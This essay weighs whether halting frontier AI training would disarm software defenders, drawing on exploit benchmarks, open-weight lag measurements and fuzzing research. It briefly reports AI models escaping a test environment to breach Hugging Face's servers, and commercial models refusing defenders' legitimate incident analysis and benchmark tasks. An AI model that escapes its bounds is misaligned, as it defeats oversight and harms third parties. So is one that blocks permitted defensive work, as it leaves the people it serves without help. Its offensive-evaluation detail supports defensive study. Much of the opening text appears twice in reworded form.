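# Do source code, telemetry and embargoed disclosure keep software defenders ahead without new AI models?

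## What does it mean to say that a training halt disarms defenders?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something it was never meant to do, such as hand over a private file or run the outsider's own code. Large programs nearly always contain some. Much of computer security depends on who finds these flaws first, people who will repair them or people who will write an exploit, which is a program or technique that uses a flaw to attack. During 2026, AI models became good at both jobs. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

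A training halt is a stop to training AI models more capable than today's. Existing models, called frozen models, stay in use, and engineers can keep improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of steps for a task. One objection is that a halt would mainly disarm defenders, because they would lose the next generation of flaw-finding models while attackers, who already break rules, would ignore the halt. How far that is true depends on what defenders have besides the models, which is easiest to see by following a flaw from discovery to repair.

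### From discovery to repair

A flaw can go unnoticed for years, and the people who might find it have different access to the software. The vendor (the company that makes a product) and the maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project) have the source code, the readable text that programmers write. They can do white-box testing, which draws on the code and their inside knowledge. An outsider testing a closed product usually has only the binary, the compiled program that ships to users, and so does black-box testing, which examines the program from outside. Either party can try fuzzing, which means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Anyone who can rebuild the program from source can also add sanitizers, checks that report a memory error when it occurs rather than later, when the program crashes somewhere else.

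What happens after someone finds a flaw depends on who found it. An attacker keeps quiet and uses the flaw, which is a zero-day until a fix is available. A researcher normally reports it privately so that the vendor can fix it first, which is called coordinated disclosure. The two agree on an embargo, a period of secrecy in which the maintainers write and test a fix. The embargo protects users only while no attacker knows about the flaw, and an attacker can learn of it through rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about. Sometimes nobody reports the flaw, and the vendor learns of it from telemetry, the data that running systems send back, such as crash reports and records of attacks.

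A flaw is still dangerous after its fix is published, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and exploit it on systems that haven't installed the fix. A flaw whose fix is public but not installed everywhere is an n-day. Installing the fix is up to the operator, whoever runs the software, and the time between a fix's publication and its installation on a given system is the patch gap. According to *Open-weight models*, a running summary by the research institute Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet shipped. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it.

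The defence works only if a finder, a maintainer and an operator all do their part, and an attacker can strike at any point in that sequence. A more capable model helps most obviously with finding flaws.

### The claim at its strongest

The claim that a training halt disarms defenders has two premises. The first is that old code still contains flaws that today's models miss and the next models will find. The second is that someone hostile will have those next models.

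There is decent evidence for the premise about old code. In November 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, a browser whose code researchers have been examining for two decades. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays the figure from the trade outlet CyberScoop. Accounts of the model's work on the Linux kernel differ a little. CyberScoop reported exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported a search that cost $1.2 million and prepared patches for 948 potential issues. These are a company's own results for its own product. A count of new flaws also doesn't show how many of them an older model would have found with the same budget, and the claim depends on that number.

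The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had OpenAI models attack a simulated, well-secured company network in which the designers had planted no way in. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also lists reasons for caution: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no person or AI was responding to the intrusion, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Breaking into a network is also a different task from searching a code base for flaws. Still, if a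 halt had left defenders with GPT-5.6 Sol while an attacker trained a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the attacker would have had an ability that no defender could rehearse against.

The claim that a halt disarms defenders assumes that some attackers keep training new models. Criminal gangs can't, because training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, so they rely on released models or stolen access. The attacker would have to be a government, or a company whose government does not enforce the halt. If there is such an attacker, the claim is strong. Its models keep finding zero-days, and defenders, who have no equal model, are less likely to rediscover them, which might have shortened the time they stayed useful. If the halt binds everybody, most of the claim no longer applies, and the remaining complaint is that defenders lose the head start that each new model used to give them.

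### What the critics of restriction oppose

Several people in and around the security industry argue that defenders need the most capable models, but they oppose less than a reader might assume.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe objects to locking down Anthropic's model and to sending security questions to weaker ones. He says defenders were losing before AI. Over his long career in the field, testers whom his employers had attack their own networks reached their objectives "to an alarming degree". He thinks frontier models are the first thing that might reverse this, by giving each human engineer perhaps a hundred agents that find and fix bugs. He accepts that locking down a model may someday make sense, but says the evidence does not yet support it.

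Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and chief information security officer of the security firm Aisle, makes a related case against gating, meaning rules about who may use a capable model, in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* She first gives the best argument for gating, which is that a capable model packs years of expertise into an easy interface, and access controls slow its spread and raise costs even if they do not stop the most determined adversaries. She replies that exploit development and defence draw on the same capability, so a gate hurts security teams, who are short of time, people and tools, more than it hinders attackers.

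Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, argues that qualified defenders should have verified, logged access to AI. His example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, but safety controls blocked the work because the material looked like an attack, so they turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. Ondrejka concedes that the controls exist because the danger is real, and he discloses that his company has a commercial interest in the rules he proposes.

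OpenAI took a similar position in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), the company rejected restricting such models to a small group of approved partners and preferred to equip vetted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. In an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI asks governments and AI companies to extend trusted access and to fund hospitals, water utilities and others with few security staff.

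None of these pieces discusses a halt to training. They object that some defenders cannot use models that already exist, and a halt would not change that. A government could halt training and, on the same day, give every hospital's security team access to the existing models. Part of the argument does apply to a halt, though. If defenders are short of people and each generation of models does more of the work per engineer, a halt would deny them the help that later models would have provided.

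Saxe also argues that if a shortage of zero-days were holding attackers back, AI tools would by now have caused a visible surge in break-ins, and he sees none. If he is right, a rule-breaking government with a better flaw-finder would gain less than the strong claim implies. His inference is weaker for quiet, patient attackers than for noisy ones, and he grants that many intrusions go unobserved.

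### The defender's window

OpenAI has the most explicit account of the head start that a halt would end. It appears in *The Defender's Window*, an essay by the company's president, Brockman, which Help Net Security covered in August in *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). In his account, a developer trains a frontier model and gives its security capabilities to trusted defenders first. Some months later, open-weight models reach a similar level, which gives attackers the capability without safeguards, since anyone who has a model's parameters can train its refusals away. Brockman says defenders should use the window between these two points to find and repair whatever flaws the new model can find, beginning with systems that face the internet.

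Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. On ExploitBench, a public test of exploit-writing against the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The results come from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but overstating a rival's strength would be unlikely to help Anthropic's sales. By this measure, the defenders' head start lasted about four months.

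A follow-up page, OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, describes two structural advantages for defenders. They can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models before attackers have open-weight models of the same strength. Only the second advantage depends on continued training. Each new frontier model gives defenders another head start, and under a halt the last head start would end without a new one to replace it.

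### How long the head start lasts

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how much earlier closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, reached the same skill as open-weight ones. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, and also tested them on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.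 It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which may make the lag look slightly longer than it is.

Other measurements put the gap in the same range. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6 of February 2026. Earlier in the year, Lyptus Research estimated the gap at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave the newest figure, putting GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on an index compiled by Epoch AI. That index and AISI's tasks measure capability differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

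When the frontier moves quickly, a lag of months can mean a large gap in ability. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Soon afterwards, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model then about to become open-weight, reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit, running the attacker's own code, in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The leading models did so in 20 on average. GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap within weeks. Then the two Astra models that solved Zero Energy moved the closed frontier forward again.

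If training beyond today's level stopped, the best closed models would stop improving, and open-weight models would catch up with them after about the length of the current lag between the two. If the halt began in December 2026, they would catch up between April and July 2027. Attackers and defenders would then be using equally capable models, a condition called model parity. Defenders would lose their lead, and attackers who rely on open-weight models would stop getting better ones.

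The arithmetic assumes that the halt lets open-weight developers close the remaining gap with closed models at their usual pace. A ban on models more capable than today's would allow this, because open-weight developers could catch up without exceeding that limit. A stricter rule that also stopped their training runs would prevent them from closing the gap, and defenders with access to closed models would keep their lead as long as nobody stole or rebuilt those models. Some defenders don't have that lead. Hugging Face's responders, for example, used an open-weight model because the closed ones refused their requests.

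### What parity leaves to defenders

The counter-argument to the disarmament claim is that some of the defenders' advantages do not come from the model, including direct access to code, the other of the two advantages OpenAI names. A company can give an agent its source code, a running copy of the service to test against, and a list of which team owns what. In its own security drive, across more than 100 service areas, OpenAI had agents try to reproduce suspected flaws in isolated copies of its systems. They reproduced 19.5% of the findings, and the false-positive rate after that check was 0.81%. An outside attacker normally has no such copy and has to experiment on the live target, where someone may notice. OpenAI used its latest models for this work, so the figures don't show how much of the result came from the access and how much from the models. OpenAI also does not apply any of this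 to a halt. It sells frontier models and advises adopting them quickly.

Vendors and maintainers also have information that does not come from training AI models. Telemetry can show them crashes and attacks on systems that outsiders never see, and coordinated disclosure tells them about a flaw before the public knows.

Saxe and Baloo would object that defenders are at a structural disadvantage, and their experience supports this. I think the two views are compatible because they describe different things.

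## What does it mean to say that a training halt disarms defenders?

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its developers never intended, such as hand over a private file or run the outsider's own code. Large programs nearly always contain some. Much of computer security depends on whether the people who find these mistakes first will repair them or write exploits, which are programs or techniques that use a mistake to attack. During 2026 AI models became good at both jobs. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that Claude Mythos Preview, which their employer Anthropic announced in April, was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

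A training halt is a stop to training AI models more capable than today's. The models that exist when it begins, the frozen models, stay in use, and engineers can keep improving the scaffold around them, meaning the software that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of steps for a task. One objection is that a halt would mainly disarm defenders, because they would lose the next generation of flaw-finding models while attackers, who already break rules, would ignore the halt. How far that is true depends on what defenders have besides the models, which is easiest to see by following a flaw from discovery to repair.

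### From discovery to repair

A flaw can go unnoticed for years, and the people who might find it have different access to the software. The vendor (the company that makes a product) and the maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project) have the source code, the readable text that programmers write. They can do white-box testing, which uses the code and their inside knowledge. An outsider probing a closed product usually has only the binary, the compiled program that ships to users, and does black-box testing from the outside. Insiders and outsiders can both try fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Anyone who can rebuild the program from source can also add sanitizers, checks that report a memory error when it occurs instead of later, when the program crashes somewhere else.

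The next step depends on who finds the flaw. An attacker keeps quiet and uses it, and it is a zero-day for as long as no fix is available. A researcher normally reports it privately so that the vendor can fix it before it becomes public (coordinated disclosure), and the two agree on an embargo, a period of secrecy in which the vendor writes and tests a fix. The embargo protects users only while no attacker knows about the flaw. Rediscovery is when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about. Sometimes nobody reports the flaw, and the vendor learns of it from telemetry, the data that running systems send back, such as crash reports and records of attacks.

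Attackers can still exploit a flaw after its fix is published, because not everyone has installed the fix. A flaw at this stage is called an n-day. The operator, whoever runs the software, has to install the fix, and the time between a fix's publication and its installation on a given system is the patch gap. During the gap, attackers can read the fix to learn where the flaw is. According to *Open-weight models*, a running summary by the research institute Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet shipped to build working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it.

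An attacker can strike at any point in this sequence, but the defence works only if someone finds the flaw, a maintainer fixes it and an operator installs the fix. A more capable model most obviously helps with finding the flaw.

### The claim at its strongest

The claim that a training halt disarms defenders assumes that old code still contains flaws that today's models miss and the next models will find, and that someone hostile will have those models.

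There is decent evidence for the premise about old code. In November 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, had found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, a browser that researchers have been searching for two decades. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays the figure from the trade outlet CyberScoop. Accounts of the model's work on the Linux kernel differ a little. CyberScoop reported exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported a search that cost $1.2 million and prepared patches for 948 potential issues. These are OpenAI's results for its own product. They also don't show how many of the flaws an older model would have found with the same budget, which is the number needed to judge the claim.

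The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, offers a cleaner comparison between generations in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Those two OpenAI models took over a simulated, well-secured company network in every completed run, although the designers had planted no way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also lists reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no person or AI was responding to the intrusion, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Breaking into a network also differs from searching source code for vulnerabilities. Still, if a halt had frozen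 defenders at GPT-5.6 Sol while an attacker trained a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, no defender could have rehearsed against that ability.

The claim that a training halt disarms defenders assumes that some attacker keeps training new models. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, so a criminal gang cannot do this and has to use models that others release, or steal access to them. The attacker would have to be a government, or a company whose government does not enforce the halt. If there is such an attacker, the claim is strong. The attacker's models will keep finding zero-days, and defenders without an equal model will be less likely to rediscover those flaws, when rediscovery might have shortened the time they stayed useful. If the halt binds everybody, most of this problem disappears, though defenders still lose the head start that each new model used to give them.

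### What the critics of restriction oppose

Several people in and around the security industry argue that defenders need the most capable models, but they oppose something narrower than a reader might assume.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe objects to locking down Anthropic's model and to passing security questions to weaker ones. During his long career in the field, testers assigned by his employers to attack their own networks reached their objectives "to an alarming degree". He argues that defenders were losing before AI, and that frontier models might finally reverse this by giving each human engineer perhaps a hundred agents that find and fix bugs. He allows that locking down a model may someday make sense, but says the evidence does not yet support doing so.

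In the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and chief information security officer of the security firm Aisle, makes a related case against gating, meaning rules about who may use a capable model. She says the best argument for gating is that a capable model compresses years of expertise into an easy interface, and access controls slow its spread and raise costs even if they do not stop the most determined adversaries. She replies that exploit development and defence draw on the same capability, so a gate hurts security teams, who are short of time, people and tools, more than it hinders attackers.

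Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, bases his argument on an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI services, but the services' safety controls could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. The responders then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. Ondrejka wants verified, logged access for qualified defenders. He concedes that the controls exist because the danger is real, and discloses that his company has a commercial interest in the rules he proposes.

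OpenAI's position in April 2026 was similar. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the company opposed restricting such models to a small group of approved partners and preferred to equip vetted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments and AI companies to extend trusted access and to help hospitals, water utilities and others with few security staff.

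None of these pieces discusses a halt to training. They object that some defenders cannot use models that already exist, and a halt would not change that. A government could halt training and give every hospital's security team access to the existing models on the same day. But part of the argument does apply to a halt. If defenders are short of people, and each generation of models takes over more of each engineer's work, a halt would deny them help they would otherwise have had.

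Another of Saxe's arguments weakens the strong claim. He reasons that if a shortage of zero-days were holding attackers back, AI tools would already have caused a visible surge in break-ins, and he sees none. If he is right, a government that broke the rules and had a better tool for finding flaws would gain less than the strong claim implies. The inference is weaker for quiet, patient attackers than for noisy ones, and Saxe acknowledges that many intrusions go unobserved.

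### The defender's window

OpenAI has the most explicit account of the head start that a halt would end. Its president, Brockman, gives it in *The Defender's Window*, an essay that Help Net Security covered in August in *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). In his account, a developer trains a frontier model and gives its security capabilities to trusted defenders first. Some months later, open-weight models reach a similar level. Attackers then have the capability too, without dependable safeguards, because anyone who holds a model's parameters can train its refusals away. The window is the months in between, which he says defenders should use to repair whatever flaws the new model can find, starting with systems that face the internet.

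Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. On ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits against the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On this measure, the defenders' head start lasted about four months, though the results come from Anthropic, which sells closed models and could benefit from alarm about an open rival.

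OpenAI's follow-up page, *The defender's window is closing*, describes two structural advantages for defenders. They can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models before attackers have open-weight models of the same strength. Only this head start depends on continued training. Each new frontier model gives defenders another one, so under a halt the last head start would end and no new one would follow.

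### How long the head start lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures how much earlier closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, came out than open-weight models of equal skill. The testers used 70 narrow tasks in areas like reverse engineering and web exploitation, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the narrow tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models four months older. On the simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such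 networks. It also says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which may make the lag look slightly longer than it is.

Other measurements of the gap roughly agree. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6 of February 2026. Lyptus Research estimated the gap at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The most recent estimate, from October, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which finds that GLM-5.3 trails the closed frontier by 6 to 7 months on Epoch AI's cyber index. That index and AISI's tasks measure capability differently, so the higher number is not evidence that the gap has widened again.

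A lag of months can hide a large gap in ability when the frontier moves quickly. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In late July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model then about to become open-weight, reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit, running the attacker's own code, in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap a month later, but the closed frontier then advanced again with the two Astra models that solved Zero Energy.

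Suppose open-weight models match the best closed models from a time L earlier. If a halt at time T stops anyone from training models more capable than the best closed ones, open-weight models would keep improving until they catch up at about T + L. A halt that began in December 2026 would lead to model parity, where attackers and defenders use equally capable models, between about April and July 2027. Defenders would lose their lead in model capability, and attackers who rely on open-weight models would stop getting better ones.

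The arithmetic depends on open-weight developers closing the remaining gap with closed models at their usual pace, and on the halt allowing them to. A ban on models more capable than today's would allow it, because open-weight models could catch up without exceeding the limit. A stricter rule that also stopped open-weight training runs would keep the gap the same, and defenders with access to closed models would keep their lead as long as nobody stole or rebuilt those models. Not every defender has that lead. Hugging Face's responders worked with an open-weight model because the commercial services had blocked the task.

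### What parity leaves to defenders

The counter-argument to the claim that a halt disarms defenders is that some of their advantages do not come from the model. One is direct access to code, which OpenAI lists alongside the head start. A company can give an agent its source code, a running copy of the service to test against, and a list of which team owns what. In a security drive covering more than 100 of its service areas, OpenAI had agents try to reproduce suspected flaws in isolated copies of its systems. They reproduced 19.5% of the findings, and the false-positive rate after that check was 0.81%. An outside attacker normally has no such copy and has to experiment on the live target, where someone may notice. OpenAI used its latest models for this work, so the figures do not show how much of the result came from the access and how much from the models. OpenAI also does not apply any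 of this to a halt. It sells frontier models and advises defenders to start using them quickly.

Vendors and maintainers also have information that does not come from training AI models. Telemetry can show them crashes and attacks on systems that outsiders never see, and they learn of a flaw through coordinated disclosure before the public does.

Saxe and Baloo would object that defenders start from behind, and experience supports them. Their view is compatible with OpenAI's, because Saxe has in mind whole organisations with years of neglected problems and too few people to deal with them, while the edge OpenAI describes concerns one task, finding flaws in code that the defender owns. That edge is worth little to a team that cannot keep up with repairs, and Baloo points to open-source maintainers who already have more AI-generated reports than they can review. Yet in the Help Net Security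 interview, she advises security chiefs to plan for "capability parity rather than capability exclusivity". She expects the winner in five years to be whoever is fastest, because raw intelligence from AI models will be a commodity. That belief gives her less reason to fear a halt than her case against gating might suggest.

Whether an advantage would count under a halt depends on three tests. The first is whether attackers lack it. Public source code fails this test because attackers can read it too, and an embargoed report passes only until somebody leaks it or finds the same flaw.

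The next test is whether an advantage survives when attackers and defenders have equally capable models. An advantage passes if the same model works better for the defender than for the attacker because the defender can give it information the attacker can't. A head start on frontier models fails by definition, since it depends on the defender having a better model.

The last test is whether defenders can use the information with the tools available during a halt. These are the frozen models, fuzzers, sanitizers, and any scaffolds engineers build later. An archive of crash reports that only a future model could interpret would be useless to its owner until the halt ended.

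## How much does source code help, and do attackers lack it?

How much defenders gain from having their own source code depends on how much more a tool finds with the source than without it, and on whether attackers have the source too. Both vary with the kind of software. Anyone can read the Linux kernel's source, while Microsoft distributes Windows as a compiled program. The code behind a bank's website normally stays on the bank's servers, so an outsider has neither the source nor the compiled program and can only send requests and study the replies.

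### What source code and a working build allow

Suppose a program that reads image files sets aside 100 bytes for a header but mistakenly copies in 104. The four extra bytes overwrite neighbouring data, often with no visible effect, but a sanitizer would catch the error. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *CyberGym* that the developer switches on the sanitizer with an option in the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a binary. The compiler then inserts a check at each risky operation, such as a memory access. If a check fails, the program stops and prints a detailed error report.

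Outsiders who can't rebuild a program from source have partial substitutes. Windows comes with Driver Verifier, which can place blocks of memory next to memory that can't be accessed, so that an overrun crashes the system immediately. Kim, Lee and colleagues used it to check flaws that AI agents had reported in Windows, in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026). They had to leave it off for the core of the kernel because booting took too long with it on.

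A compiler can also help a fuzzer choose its inputs. Random inputs rarely get far into a program, because the first check on the file format rejects them. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the compiler adds a small marker to each branch of the program, and the fuzzer records which markers each input reaches. It keeps any input that reaches new code and tries variations of it, so it reaches deeper code over millions of runs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously, with sanitizers on, for open-source projects whose developers sign up. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by May 2025. But Wang and colleagues cite research in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in these projects.

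Debug symbols link positions in a binary to the names programmers gave to functions, variables and the fields of data structures. Anyone with the source can generate the full set. Vendors usually remove it before shipping, although Microsoft publishes a reduced set for Windows. To read a binary, an analyst uses a decompiler, which reconstructs an approximate version of the source. Kim and colleagues found that, even with Microsoft's symbols, the free decompiler Ghidra gave the field's name in only 2% of the places where code reads or writes a fixed position in memory. The commercial tool IDA Pro did so in 14%. Elsewhere the reader sees a number where the programmer wrote a name such as "length".

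Test suites matter mostly for repair. Programmers write them to check that the software still does its job, and a maintainer can rerun them after a change to see what broke. In the 920 open-source vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected, the median fix changed 7 lines in one file and the median code base had 613,227 lines, so writing the fix is a small part of the repair.

Static analysis tools look for dangerous patterns in code without running it, such as text from a web form that reaches a database command unchecked. They can raise many false alarms. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites evaluations in which false-positive rates ran from a few percent to over 40%, and a survey in which about 20% of developers used such tools. The tools tend to do worse or fail on code decompiled from binaries, according to *VulDec* (2026).

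An AI agent can combine all of this. OpenAnt, an open-source tool that Korda and Evron built at the security firm Knostic, first uses ordinary software, with no AI model, to extract every function in a code base and map which functions call which. It then follows the calls from the entry points, where outside input arrives, and drops every function that outside input cannot reach. For the encryption library OpenSSL, this cut 15,232 functions to 390. An AI model then explored the code around those 390 and kept the 49 that looked both vulnerable and exposed.

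A stronger model examines each remaining function together with the functions it calls, and identifies where the input comes from and what could go wrong. It then has to act as a remote attacker with a browser but no administrator password, and try several routes before concluding that there is no way in. For each suspected flaw that remains, a model writes a test and runs it in an isolated container with a two-minute limit. If the test doesn't build, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to three times.

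Korda and Evron ran this method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, models from 2025, so it would still be usable if work on new models halted. It looks only for outside input that reaches a dangerous operation without a proper check, not for flaws such as a missing resource limit or two components that interpret a protocol differently. The initial filter can also miss an entry point, in which case the model never examines the code behind it.

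### Fuzzing with and without the compiler

Fuzzing has the longest record of comparisons between source and binary, and the gap has narrowed a great deal. Without the source, a fuzzer needs another way to see which parts of the program an input reaches, such as running the binary inside an emulator that translates its instructions as it goes. *Full-speed Fuzzing* (2018) measured overheads as high as 1000% for this mode of the fuzzer AFL, so a run took about eleven times as long as normal. *Same Coverage, Less Bloat* (2022) still put the overhead of tracing a binary at up to a hundred times that of tracing with a compiler's help. It also described how to avoid most of that overhead by tracing only the inputs that reach new code, roughly one in 10,000. Fuzzers that did this ran five or six times faster than the leading alternatives for binaries.

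Another approach is to rewrite the binary once, before fuzzing begins, to insert the markers that a compiler would have added. *PeAR* (2026) does this and reaches about as much of the program's code as fuzzers with compiler instrumentation do. Two advanced features made it four times as fast as its basic version.

Fuzzers with equal coverage can still get different results, because coverage measures only which code the inputs execute. A fuzzer without sanitizers can trigger the four-byte overrun in the image reader without detecting it. An attacker with a large budget can close most of the remaining speed gap by renting more machines, but can't buy knowledge of the program in the same way. This makes the results for AI agents more important, since agents use names, comments and structure better than fuzzers do.

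### AI agents with and without the source

The only recent experiment to compare matched attacks with and without source code used Android apps. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents two hours per attempt to find and demonstrate a flaw in 13 open-source apps. In half the runs, an agent had only the app as users receive it, after a tool had scrambled its internal names. In the other half, it also had the source code. The agents played either a malicious app on the victim's phone or a remote attacker with an ordinary account. The researchers scored each attempt by replaying it and running hidden checks of things the app should guarantee, for example that one user can't read another's files.

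The agents succeeded in 41 of 125 combinations of agent, app and attacker role (32.8%) when they had the source code, and in 36 of 125 (28.8%) when they had only the scrambled app. Counting distinct flaws gives slightly stronger evidence that source code helps. The agents found 17 flaws with the source and 12 without it, including seven found only with the source and two found only without it.

The true effect may be larger. The apps are open source, so the models may have seen the code in training, and a model that remembers the source gains less from receiving it. Each Claude agent scored the same with and without source, but Claude Opus 5 refused the task in 42.4% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25%, which would hide some of any benefit from the source. The other three agents all improved with source. Android apps are also easier to decompile than C programs because their compiled form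 keeps more of the original structure, so the result may not carry over to operating systems and browsers.

In a harder test, Kim and colleagues gave agents binaries of twelve Windows 11 kernel components, in virtual machines with no internet access, and asked for any flaw that would crash the system. Seven models found flaws in all twelve components. Across all the experiments, 146 distinct flaws still caused a crash in a version of Windows released nine months later. In the main comparison, GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws at $37 each in model usage, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19 at $11 each.

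These counts somewhat overstate the danger. Three quarters of the findings in the main comparison came from three components that read disk images, so an attacker would have to get someone to open a malicious image or plug in a malicious drive. Many of the flaws only crash the machine or leak a little memory. Of 248 findings, 64 fell into the two more serious classes, in which an attacker might run code or gain higher privileges. Still, the agents found these flaws without the source, in code that Microsoft's own engineers and tools had examined for years.

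The experiment has no arm with the Windows source, so it can't show how much better the same agents would do in Microsoft's position. It does show what happens when the researchers take information away. They reran GPT-6 Sol with a smaller budget under different conditions:

| What the agent had | Flaws per run of twelve components |
|---|---|
| Symbols and the decompiler Binary Ninja | 87 |
| Symbols and the decompiler IDA Pro | 85 |
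| Symbols and the decompiler Ghidra | 70 |
| Ghidra without symbols | 44 |
| Symbols without a decompiler | 23 |

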